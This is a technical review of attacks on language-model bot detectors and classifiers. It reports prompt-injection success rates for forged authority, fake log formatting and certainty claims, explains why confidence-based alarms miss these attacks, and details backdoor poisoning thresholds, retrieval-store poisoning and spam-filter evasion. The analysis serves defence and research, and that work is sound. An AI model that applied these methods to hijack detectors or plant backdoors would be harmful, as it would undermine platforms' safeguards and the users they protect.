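Tests of other models on other classification tasks suggest that some injections that worked on Orenstein and Birman's small models may fail elsewhere, while different ones succeed.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied models that sort security logs, the records of traffic to an organisation's servers. As in bot detection, the attacker writes part of the evidence. Anyone who sends a request to a server chooses the web address and browser name that the log records, and can put an instruction in either. The researchers generated synthetic logs, inserted an instruction into one field of each of 120 malicious entries, and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to classify the entries.

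When the injected text ordered the model to disregard earlier instructions, the model labelled none of the 120 malicious entries benign, even with no defence in the prompt. But when the text claimed to come from someone with authority, such as a security administrator, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries benign. When the text imitated the log's own formatting, for example with a false end marker and a ready-made verdict, the model labelled 17% benign.

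A structured prompt reduced the success rate of forged authority from 68% to 15%. It wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Adding a keyword filter to this prompt gave 22%, and restricting the output to fixed labels gave 33%. With 120 entries per test, the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance, but the rise to 33% is less likely to be. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having to choose between two labels made the model answer "benign" more often, although they describe that version as allowing three labels.

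The failure of direct orders matters for Orenstein and Birman's results because their sample texts for refusal and exhaustion both begin with one. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from older published findings. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time, but none succeeded against the real model. Applying success rates from Llama-3-8B to a current detector could produce a similar error. However, gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024, and reading one short log entry differs from reading 200 posts.

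The type of output also affected the results. When the researchers asked for a written summary instead of a label, imitating the log's formatting succeeded 96% of the time without a defence. The summaries left the attack out or played it down, but almost never explicitly called it benign. A platform that has a model summarise suspicious accounts for its moderators could have the same problem, and checking the final label wouldn't reveal it.

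### One sentence that claims certainty

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested more recent systems on news articles. Each system assigned an article to one of four topics and returned a probability for each topic. Three of the systems (gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash) ran behind commercial interfaces. For each of 200 articles, the researchers drew a wrong topic at random and injected text to try to make the system choose it. They counted a hijack when the system chose that topic with the injected text but not without it.

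Their plain note was formatted as a system message and falsely stated that editors had already verified the article's topic. It hijacked 16–50% of eligible calls on the three commercial systems, meaning calls on articles that the system hadn't already assigned to the attacker's topic. When the researchers added one handwritten sentence that called the label certain and asked for full probability, the hijack rate rose to 95–99%. A direct order to ignore all instructions, with similar claims of certainty, succeeded less often than the plain note on four of the five systems they tested. This agrees with the log study's finding that false authority now works better than a direct order.

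The plain note contains no request, so it is arguably false evidence rather than an injection, like a bot's false claim to be verified. The longer note makes a request. An operator could similarly combine a false claim that the platform has verified an account with an instruction about the verdict. Teaching a model to ignore instructions in posts would then solve only part of the problem, because the false claim would remain.

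None of the prompts in this study warned the model to ignore instructions in the article. The log study suggests that such a warning could lower the hijack rates considerably, but it has not been tested against the longer note.

Models may be easier to hijack when they detect bots than when they work on news. Yao and colleagues also tested models on an easy task and a harder one, with 1,800 attacked calls per task. Kimi-K3 was hijacked 36 times on the easy task, where its accuracy without attacks was 99.5%, and 337 times on the harder one, where it was 77.5%. Hijacks rose from 52 to 521 for Qwen3.8-Flash, but only from 739 to 801 for gpt-6-luna. The wording of the attacks also differed between the tasks, so difficulty may not explain the whole increase. But published accuracies for bot detection mostly lie between those of the two tasks, and the evidence about many accounts is ambiguous.

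Hiding a detector's scores from operators would give little protection against this attack, because an operator wouldn't need much feedback to use it. Yao and colleagues wrote their sentence without querying any model. They also ran an automated search over 840 combinations of handwritten parts, guided by the systems' probabilities, but the result was hardly better on the commercial systems.

### Why a confidence alarm misses the hijacks

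A platform could try to detect an injection by checking whether the model becomes less sure of its answer. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a system gave a sports article a probability of 1.00 for Sports. After the plain note was added, it chose World with a probability of 0.80. Yao and colleagues tested a detector that flags an input when the probability of the chosen label is too low.

Low confidence separated hijacked answers from clean ones fairly well. In the main test of the alarm, the AUC for the plain note was 0.80–0.91 on the three commercial systems, meaning that a random hijacked answer was less confident than a random clean one 80–91% of the time. But when the researchers set the alarm to sound on at most 5% of clean answers, it missed 51–70% of these hijacks. For the note that claimed certainty, the AUC was still 0.70–0.79, but the alarm missed 99–100% of the hijacks.

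A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the model answers 100 clean articles. It gives 90 of the answers a probability of 0.99 and the other ten probabilities between 0.50 and 0.75, with five of them below 0.65. Suppose also that every hijacked answer has a probability of 0.80.

- A hijacked answer is less confident than 90 of the 100 clean answers, so the AUC is 0.90.
- To sound on no more than five clean answers, the alarm has to use a threshold of about 0.65.
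- Every hijacked answer is above 0.65, so the alarm misses all of them.

Although the AUC depends on the many clean answers that are almost certain, the threshold depends on the few doubtful ones, and in the real test it fell at probabilities of 0.62–0.70. The attacker only has to make the model more confident than it is in its most doubtful clean answers, even if it is less confident than usual.

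The figures for the plain note are rough, because the 95% intervals for individual systems range from 21% to 100% of hijacks missed. The result for the longer note is much more reliable. Adding only the claim that the label was certain, without asking for a probability, already raised the share of hijacks missed to 67–92%.

Raising the threshold would catch more hijacks but also send more unhijacked answers for review. A 5% alarm rate already means 50,000 reviews for every million accounts. The ranking could also be worse for bots than for news. On the harder task, the AUC for low confidence ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 and was clearly better than chance on only two of the five systems. Orenstein and Birman's one-word answers are not enough to tell whether the ranking is worse for bots.

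Asking a second time didn't help much either. Yao and colleagues gave the article with the longer note to a second commercial system, and it chose the attacker's topic in 99–100% of the cases where the first did. Asking the same system again with the question reworded and the options shuffled also failed to stop the attack. The injected text is in the input each time, so agreement between two answers is weak evidence that either is right.

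### Injections outside the laboratory

People place injections in public text. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Both figures count attempts, which may never reach a model or may fail when they do.

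The confirmed exploits they describe include data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, remote code execution through GitHub Copilot and an account takeover in a browser that a language model operates. All three involve assistants that can open files, run code or use someone's login. None concerns bot detection, and no study described here, including Orenstein and Birman's, documents an injection against a platform's working bot detector. The accounts in TwiBot-20 date from before bot detectors used language models, so Orenstein and Birman had to add the injections themselves.

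A lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no one has tried this. If an injection succeeds, the detector labels the account "human" and the account stays online, just as an ordinary person's would. To notice the injection, the platform would have to search the posts for instructions or review the account by hand, and it would have little reason to publish what it found.

Public competitions give some idea of how often attacks succeed. In the two whose results Damianakis and Psounis examined, only about 2% of the distinct attack texts achieved their goal. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, an operator would need about 35 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. With a surrogate model, an operator could easily make that many. The successful text might not work on the platform's detector, though, because the same injection can affect models very differently. With the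 refusal text in Orenstein and Birman's tests, Gemma caught 21 bots, Mistral 245 and Llama 314.

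## Changing the model through its training data, stored examples or weights

If a bot operator gets misleading accounts into the data that a platform uses to train its detector, the error stays in the model after those accounts are gone, and other bots may benefit from it. This form of model manipulation is called poisoning. A prompt injection, by contrast, stops working once the operator deletes the post that contains it.

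Orenstein and Birman left these attacks out of their study, and no published experiment appears to have poisoned a bot detector that uses a language model. Measurements of their effects therefore have to come from other classifiers and tasks.

An attacker has five main routes. (An adapter, in the last row, is a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves.)

| Route | What the attacker has to achieve | What remains after the attacker leaves | What removes it |
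|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled accounts | Get bots into the training set with the label "human" | Whatever the model learned from the wrong labels | Correcting the labels and retraining |
| Backdoor | Get a trigger, such as a phrase, into accounts labelled "human" | A link between the trigger and "human" that any later bot can use | Retraining a clean model without those accounts |
| Retrieved examples | Get a misleading account into the store of solved cases | The stored entry | Deleting the entry |
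| False user reports | Get the platform to accept reports as labels | Wrong labels, which affect every later retraining | Tracing and deleting those labels, then retraining |
| Tampered weights or adapter | Get the platform to install the file | The file and every model that someone tuned from it | Replacing the file and rebuilding those models |

### A phrase that the detector learns to treat as human

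A backdoor is a response that a model learns in training and gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. In a bot detector, the trigger could be a phrase in an account's self-description, and the response would be "human". Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each example's label more likely, so if a phrase occurs only in accounts labelled "human", the model can learn to rely on it. The model may then answer "human" even when everything else about an account suggests a bot.

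Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) demonstrated such an attack on versions of T5, an older language model, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They trained the models on ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic comments, with roughly 500 examples from each. They put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the datasets. Each poisoned example contained the trigger phrase "James Bond", and in the most direct version, a negative text was labelled "positive".

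The team then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned James Bond, taken from 13 tasks not used in training. Models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of these texts, while their accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the 770-million-parameter model.

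The choice of examples matters. Wan and colleagues reasoned from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each phrase in a text. If the sum is s, one training step with the label "positive" raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

(number of times the trigger occurs) / (1 + eˢ).

With one occurrence of the trigger, the fraction is about 0.02 for a text that the classifier already considers clearly positive (s = 4), so that text has little effect, compared with 0.98 for one it considers clearly negative (s = −4). The most effective poisoned examples therefore repeat the trigger and look as unlike their label as possible.

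Poisoning also works with correct labels, which matters for bots because the operator doesn't choose the labels. Wan and colleagues searched for positive texts that a model misclassified as negative. Similarly, a bot operator could run a few accounts by hand, so that "human" is the correct label, but make them look automated and repeat the trigger in their posts. An annotator who labelled these accounts correctly would still add poisoned examples to the dataset.

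A trigger can be a grammatical structure or a style of writing instead of a phrase. *GradSentry* (2026), which presents a method for filtering out poisoned training samples, describes earlier attacks that used such triggers. A platform couldn't find these triggers by searching for repeated words.

### How many accounts a backdoor needs

Feng and colleagues tuned their detectors on 1,000 annotated accounts, so an operator who controlled ten of them would control 1% of the training data. That percentage is a poor guide to whether a backdoor will work.

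Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

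Tuning an existing model is closer to what a bot detector's builder does. Souly and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once the data included between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed fell from 90 at the lowest rate they tried to 20 at the highest.

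They also fitted an equation to the results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned samples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

For n = 1,000, the equation gives a success rate of 11% with ten poisoned samples, 47% with 20 and 97% with 50. With 50 poisoned samples in a dataset of 100,000, the rate is still 95%. The equation probably overestimates the attacker's success when there are few poisoned samples, since it reaches 80% at about 32 samples, while the experiments needed at least 50.

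Ten accounts in 1,000 would therefore probably not create a reliable backdoor, unless the builder used a high learning rate. An operator would need about 50 to 90, or 5–9% of the data. If the platform enlarged the training set to 100,000 accounts, the same number would be less than 0.1% of the data and might work almost as well.

These figures are for switching languages, and a model may need more or fewer examples to learn to answer "human" instead of "bot". *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the way a model represents word positions, and its tests included classification. The standard training set for sorting news by topic had 3,000 clean and 300 poisoned samples. The attack remained effective with only 90 poisoned samples, and also worked when the training produced an adapter instead of changing the whole model.

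### Why nobody might notice

A platform would normally check a new detector on accounts it kept out of training. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the test. A detector could catch 993 of 1,000 ordinary bots and still miss almost every bot with the trigger phrase in its profile. Guessing at the phrase wouldn't help much either, because Souly and colleagues found that the tuned models mostly behaved normally when given triggers similar to the real one.

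Checking the labels instead could miss a small attack, because bot datasets already contain many questionable labels. In TwiBot-22, experts disagreed with the labels on 9.5% of a test sample. At that rate, 1,000 accounts would contain about 95 disputed labels, typically varying by about nine through chance. If an attacker labelled ten of the bots "human", the expected total would rise to about 104, which would look like ordinary variation.

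Sixty would be easier to notice. If experts relabelled all 1,000 accounts, they would find about 149 disagreements, which is far more than chance would explain, but the platform would have to know the usual error rate already to see that. If experts checked a random 100, they would expect about 15 disagreements instead of nine or ten, and might well put the difference down to chance.

Ordinary labelling errors do less damage than the same number of poisoned labels, because the model can't learn a simple rule from mislabelled accounts unless they have something in common. Poisoned accounts share a trigger, so a platform could look for features that are unusually common among accounts whose "human" labels are disputed. This would miss accounts that an operator runs by hand, because their labels are correct.

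Automatic labelling can also help an attacker. A bot that evaded TwiBot-22's labelling rules and classifiers could have been labelled human without anyone checking it, as could a verified bot in TwiBot-20. Posts made today cannot change either dataset, so the risk is to detectors that a platform retrains on new accounts.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, looked for signs of a backdoor in the model's explanations. They planted backdoors in two models with 7 billion parameters, one of them a version of Mistral-7B, and used the models to classify sentiment, topics, types of question and toxic comments. Their audit asks the model for a label and a short reason, then checks how much of the reason comes from the input:

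drift = 1 − max(share of the reason's content words found in the input, similarity to the closest clause in the input).

When the trigger determines the label, the stated reason may have little to do with the rest of the text, so the drift is high. The audit needs 256 clean examples to set its threshold but no knowledge of the trigger. It outperformed every other method compared when attackers hadn't prepared for it. When attackers had also trained the model to give convincing reasons, even an extended version with several more checks wasn't fully effective. The audit also can't work on a detector that answers only "Bot" or "Human".

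### Public posts that return as training data

Shafee and colleagues also measured what happens when successful evasion leads to poisoning. In their threat-reporting system, alerts that analysts confirm go into the next training set.

The team used ChatGPT-4o to write 11,074 texts that sounded like security alerts but had nothing to do with security. Three analysts rejected 1,340 of them as unconvincing, and the classifier accepted 9,402 of the rest as relevant. The researchers then gave these the wrong label, added them to the training data in seven rounds, and retrained the classifier each time. The shares in the table assume that all 31,281 tweets in the original data were used for training.

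| Fake texts added so far | Share of training data | Share of real security tweets found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1,500 | 4.6% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4,500 | 12.6% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6,000 | 16.1% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 7,242 | 18.8% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8,734 | 21.8% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 9,402 | 23.1% | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Degrading the whole classifier appears to take far more poisoned data than planting a backdoor. The first 1,500 fake texts did little damage, and the F1 score fell below 0.8 only when fake texts made up almost a fifth of the data.

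The damage may also not be what a bot operator wants. If the fake texts correspond to bots that a platform has stored as humans, the real security tweets that the classifier missed correspond to people flagged as bots. These misses rose from 734 in the first round to 5,537 in the last. The errors that correspond to bots passing as human rose less, from 638 to 2,373. An operator who wanted to discredit the detector might be satisfied with that, but one who wanted to keep 500 accounts online would do better with a backdoor.

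The size of the effect is uncertain. The 750 misses reported for the fifth round would mean that the classifier found about 93% of the security tweets, but the reported share is 77%. The analysts knew that the texts were fake and judged only whether they sounded like security alerts. The simulation then used those judgements as if the analysts had confirmed real alerts, so it doesn't show how many fakes would get past analysts who were checking facts. The classifier was also a convolutional neural network, a much smaller kind of model than an LLM.

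### Reports from users

Users can influence training more directly by reporting accounts. *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods* (2021) lists a dataset of accounts reported by users of Botometer, a public bot detector, and then labelled by hand. These users helped decide which accounts entered the data, but the annotators chose the labels. If a platform used the reports themselves as labels to save money, anyone with enough accounts could control both which accounts entered the data and how they were labelled.

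An operator could report real people as bots. A detector trained on these reports would probably flag more people, and the platform might respond by acting only on the detector's most confident verdicts, which would let more bots through. Suspending the accounts that sent the reports wouldn't undo the damage. The platform would also have to know which labels came from those accounts, so it needs to store the source of each label.

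Checking every report by hand protects the labels but can overwhelm the moderators. In a separate test, Shafee and colleagues had a language model write ten paraphrases of each of 11,074 real security tweets, and the classifier passed 97,865 of the 110,740 paraphrases on to the analysts. The classifier was right to accept them, since they described real threats, but reading them at one minute each would take more than 1,600 hours. Neither study measured how well reviewers handle that many reports or how a false-report campaign affects a bot detector.

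### Attack examples in the bot class

*Adversarial Botometer*, by Najari, Rafiei and colleagues (2024), is the closest thing to a poisoning experiment in bot detection. They used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text in sequence, to tell bots' tweets from people's. They then added attack examples to the bot class. Some were real human tweets, chosen because the detector was unlikely to recognise them as attacks. The others came from a text generator trained against the detector to imitate people.

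They call this data poisoning, but an operator would want the opposite, with bots labelled as human. The generated tweets are correctly labelled, because a program wrote them, and training on them could strengthen the detector by teaching it to recognise better imitations. Human tweets in the bot class are more likely to do harm. A bot can repost a person's words, but a detector that sees only the text cannot tell the copy from the original, and might start to flag the people who write such tweets.

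The results don't show whether either happened. Najari and colleagues report the probabilities that the detector gave to bots, humans and attack examples, but not its accuracy on the same untouched accounts with and without the added examples. It is also unclear whether the detector trained on the attack examples or only classified them.

The paper's conclusion about commercial bots is doubtful too. The detector trained on commercial bots was more likely than the others to correctly label the generated tweets as bot-written, but the paper describes this as worse performance. The dataset had only 430 tweets by commercial bots, compared with 39,264 by humans, so any difference between the detectors could also come from the small sample.

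### Examples that the detector retrieves

If a detector looks up solved cases and copies them into its prompt, an attacker can manipulate it by altering those cases, without retraining the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a very small number of poisoned entries in a language model's database worked as a backdoor with a high success rate.

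How far the damage spreads depends on how the detector chooses its examples. Suppose it puts 16 labeled examples into each prompt from a store of 1,000, ten of which are bots labeled "human". If it picks at random, about 15% of prompts will include at least one of the ten, usually alongside 15 good examples. The effect would be small and spread across all accounts.

If the detector picks the stored cases most similar to the account in question, the operator can make the attack much more effective. A stored bot from a group of 500 near-identical accounts would appear in the prompts for most of the other 499 and in very few other prompts. All ten poisoned entries could appear together, so most of the examples the model saw would be wrong. The detector would still do well on a general test, because the test accounts would rarely retrieve the poisoned entries.

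The poisoned entries keep working after the operator deletes the original accounts, since the store has its own copy. But this kind of poisoning is the easiest to undo, because once a moderator finds and deletes the entries, they no longer appear in prompts.

### Whether private training data protects a platform

A platform can keep its training set secret so that outsiders cannot edit it or learn which accounts it contains. But the accounts still come from the platform, and bot operators write the content of some of them. Wan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not see the victim's model, and used a substitute model to choose their poisoned examples.

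The number of an operator's accounts that enter the training set depends largely on how the platform selects accounts for labelling. Suppose an operator has 500 accounts on a platform with 100 million. If the platform draws 1,000 accounts at random, the expected number from this operator is 0.005. But labelling is expensive, so a platform may prefer to label doubtful cases. If it draws the 1,000 from 50,000 accounts that are hard for its current detector to classify, and all 500 are among them, it will pick about ten of the operator's accounts. The operator would need about 2,500 accounts in that pool to expect 50 in the training set, and annotators would still have to label them "human".

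Secrecy makes poisoning less predictable, but random selection and independent labels probably protect the platform more. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may fail if an outside company trains the classifier on curated data from other sources. The platform would then have to trust that company's data.

### What a borrowed model brings with it

Most builders of LLM-based detectors start from a model that someone else trained. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes attackers who supply poisoned data from attackers who train the poisoned model themselves. Someone who uploads a ready-made bot detector or adapter to a public repository belongs in the second group. This attacker does not depend on annotators making mistakes and can use as many poisoned examples as needed, but has to persuade a platform to install the file.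 None of these studies documents such an attack on a bot detector.

Tuning the borrowed model on clean data may not remove the backdoor. *GradSentry* cites experiments from 2020 in which backdoors in pretrained language models survived further tuning. Souly and colleagues found that clean tuning can remove a backdoor, but bringing its success rate close to zero took up to 100,000 samples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A builder who tunes a detector on 1,000 accounts would do far less clean training.

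Training directly against the unwanted behaviour was much quicker. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 samples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. It is hard to see an equivalent for a bot detector, because "human" is the correct answer for many accounts and the platform doesn't know which bots carry the trigger.

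A detector could also inherit a backdoor from poisoned web pages in its base model's training data. Souly and colleagues' experiment used 250 poisoned documents, few enough for one person to publish. But the backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach, and the team didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their language-switching backdoor in another model mostly didn't survive a simulated version of that training. In earlier studies that they cite, some backdoors did persist, especially in larger models.

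A detector may inherit a problem from its base model even if the model's developer was not careless about bots. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, a phrase poisoned in only five datasets also affected tasks that the attacker had never touched. A phrase planted to get insults past a toxicity filter might similarly make a model more inclined to call an account human, although nobody has tested this.

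## What was taken from attacks on spam filters

Between 2004 and 2008, researchers working on email spam filters studied attack costs, how attackers learn from a detector's answers, and how they poison a filter with a small share of the data. Spammers later moved to social media, where, according to *The History of Digital Spam* (2019), automation began with tools for creating accounts in bulk. The email results explain much about attacks on bot detectors, but the numbers change because accounts differ from emails.

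### Hiding spam behind ordinary words

Many of these filters used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if the total weight of its words is above a threshold. The method is "naive" because it counts each word as separate evidence, regardless of the words around it.

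Suppose the threshold is zero and a message scores +4.0, which means a 98% probability of spam. The spammer appends words that are each about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so each lowers the score by 0.5. Eight of these words bring the score to zero, and a ninth brings it to −0.5, so the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights but learn them differently, and the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

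Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already adding random words. Common English words helped, but a spammer would have needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get a message past a filter. Words that were more frequent in ordinary text than in known spam worked much better. With news articles as the ordinary text, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes, and with Usenet posts, 149 were enough against maximum entropy. The best source of words for either filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer who prepared the attack on the wrong kind of surrogate would have had to add more words.

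### A game with costs on both sides

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which both players have costs. The filter first learns from mail that nobody has altered. The spammer then finds the cheapest change that would get each message x through as x′, and makes it only if

cost of changing x to x′ < value of passing − value of being blocked.

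To adapt, the filter then takes each message that looks legitimate, finds the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into it, and counts their probabilities towards the message being spam.

In the main experiment, the spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that passed and lost one for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer added words, while the adapted filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted one 164.

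This recovery is close to a best case, because Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer assumed the filter had not adapted. When they repeated the game, it never settled. The words the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, then went back to them once they looked legitimate again. A platform that retrained its bot detector only on recent accounts could lose its protection against old tricks in the same way.

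The filter's penalties were unequal too. It lost one unit for each spam message it missed and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked. The untuned bot detectors score badly under even the mildest of these penalties. Suppose a platform scores one point for each correct verdict, −1 for each missed bot and −10 for each person it flags. If 10% of 1,000 accounts are bots, Llama-3-8B would score about −750 before any attack, because it flags 159 people. Labelling every account human would score +800.

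### Learning from the filter's answers

A spammer rarely knows a filter's weights, but may be able to open an account behind the filter and see which test messages arrive. Lowd and Meek designed a search for this situation:

1. The spammer takes a legitimate message and changes it word by word into a spam message until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by only one word, so both are usually close to the threshold.
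2. The spammer adds dictionary words to the barely blocked version, one at a time. Any word that gets it through is a good word.
3. In a longer version of the search, the spammer also compares the good words with each other and keeps the strongest.

The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages the search needed.

| Choice of words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: tests | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: tests |
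|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate when it wasn't under attack, but it was much easier to fool because it gave a few words very large weights. A platform that chose its bot detector only by its accuracy without attacks could likewise end up with one that is easier to fool.

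Whether this testing is worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wanted to send ten million emails, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Lowd and Meek (2005) also proved, in *Adversarial Learning*, that such a search can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that the filter adds up weights for the presence or absence of words and every change counts equally. The number of tests the spammer needs grows only polynomially with the number of words.

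The search starts from a message that passes the filter and compares it with the spam the spammer would like to send. It undoes the differences one by one, or replaces two of them with a single new one, as long as the message still passes. The disguise that remains has at most twice as many changes as the smallest one possible. If one with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message past the filter than two of the current ones, and the search would have found that swap. In tests on the Hotmail filters, the typical disguise had 11–17% more changes than the smallest one, and the worst had 50% more. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list. These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search failed at its first step.

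### Diluting an account with ordinary posts

A bot account can add ordinary posts, much as a spammer adds good words to an email. Suppose a detector classifies each post separately and flags an account if most of its posts look automated. If 70 of a bot's 100 posts look automated, the detector flags it. If the bot then adds 41 ordinary posts, only 70 of 141 look automated, and it passes without deleting any spam. A detector that averages the scores of an account's posts has a similar weakness.

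Bots were already mixing malicious posts with harmless ones a decade ago. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) described three groups of bots on Twitter. Almost 1,000 accounts promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. They posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotes, songs and YouTube videos, but retweeted each of the candidate's posts within minutes. Another 3,457 accounts advertised a mobile app, and most of their tweets were harmless. The third group mixed links to products on Amazon with genuine tweets. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) says that newer bots typically post a few malicious messages among many neutral ones.

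A detector could count an account's suspicious posts instead of calculating their share of the total. If 1% of people's posts looked automated and the errors were independent, a person with 200 posts would have about two such posts, and fewer than one person in 10,000 would have ten or more. A limit of ten would then catch the bot with 70 spam posts however many ordinary ones it added. But errors on the same person's posts tend to be correlated, so the limit would have to be higher in practice. And if the detector reads only the latest 200 posts, the operator can add ordinary posts until the old spam is no longer read, and keep new spam below the limit.

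Comparing accounts is harder to defeat by dilution. The Rome accounts retweeted the same person at the same moments, and that pattern remains no matter how many songs they post. Cresci reports that several research teams began to look for such coordination in 2012–13. A language model that receives one account per prompt, as in Orenstein and Birman's detector, can't detect this coordination.

### Spoiling the training mail

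Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter, through its training data. Their attacker wanted the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the victim would switch it off. The attack emails contained long lists of ordinary words, and the victim correctly labelled them as spam. SpamBayes first computes a score for each word from the share of spam and the share of legitimate messages that contain it:

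score = share of spam / (share of spam + share of legitimate mail).

A word that occurs in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages has a spam score of 0.002 / 0.022, or 0.09, which makes it a strong sign of legitimate mail. If the victim then trains the filter on 101 attack emails that are labeled as spam and all contain the word, the score rises to 0.52, and the word no longer helps separate spam from legitimate mail. The attack does this to tens of thousands of words at once.

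The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail after training on about 10,000 emails, 101 of which were attack emails that each contained a list of 90,000 words from Usenet. The attack emails were only about 1% of the messages, but they would have contained about three times as many words as all the other mail together. A bot can't write that much, because 200 posts of 280 characters have room for only about 10,000 words.

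Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the 20 messages tested. It used 300 attack emails, which they report as 16% of the training mail, although 300 is only 6% of the 5,000 messages in the inbox. An operator could try something similar against a critic by running obvious bots that write about the critic's subjects in the critic's vocabulary. The platform would correctly label them as bots, and a detector trained on those labels might then flag the critic.

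As a defence, the team trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected any message that did too much damage. This caught every email with a long word list and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It missed the emails aimed at a single message, because their damage wouldn't appear until that message arrived. This check would probably miss a backdoor in a language model for the same reason.

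### Retraining, and who supplies the labels

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found against good words. The attacks based on test messages had reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining with attacked messages included, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. But the spammer in this test apparently kept using words found against the old filters. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

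Retraining also requires correct labels. People who receive spam usually recognise it, even when it ends with a list of odd words, but bots are harder to recognise. Cresci reports an experiment in which hundreds of experienced social media users identified 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. A platform that retrained on such judgements would label about three-quarters of the newer bots as human, which could make its detector worse at catching them.

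### Where an account differs from an email

A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter blocks one message, but a bot operator loses the whole account when it is suspended. A bot detector can also use evidence other than an account's words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat words as neutral if an attacker could easily guess them. A bot detector that applied this idea would give little weight to an account's self-description and more to its age. Follower counts are less trustworthy than age, because Cresci found fake followers on sale for as little as $12 per 1,000. The Rome accounts had thousands of followers, most of them real people.

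A language model also doesn't add up fixed word weights, so the calculation with nine good words has no direct equivalent. The effect of a word depends on its context, and a list of unrelated words could itself look suspicious. Lowd and Meek expected spammers to avoid this by hiding the list in plausible text, perhaps with a language model that builds sentences from given words. Bot operators can easily do this now. But they lose the guarantee of finding a disguise that needs few changes, because the proof requires each change to have the same effect wherever it appears. An operator can still search by trial and error on a surrogate, but nobody can predict how good the result will be.

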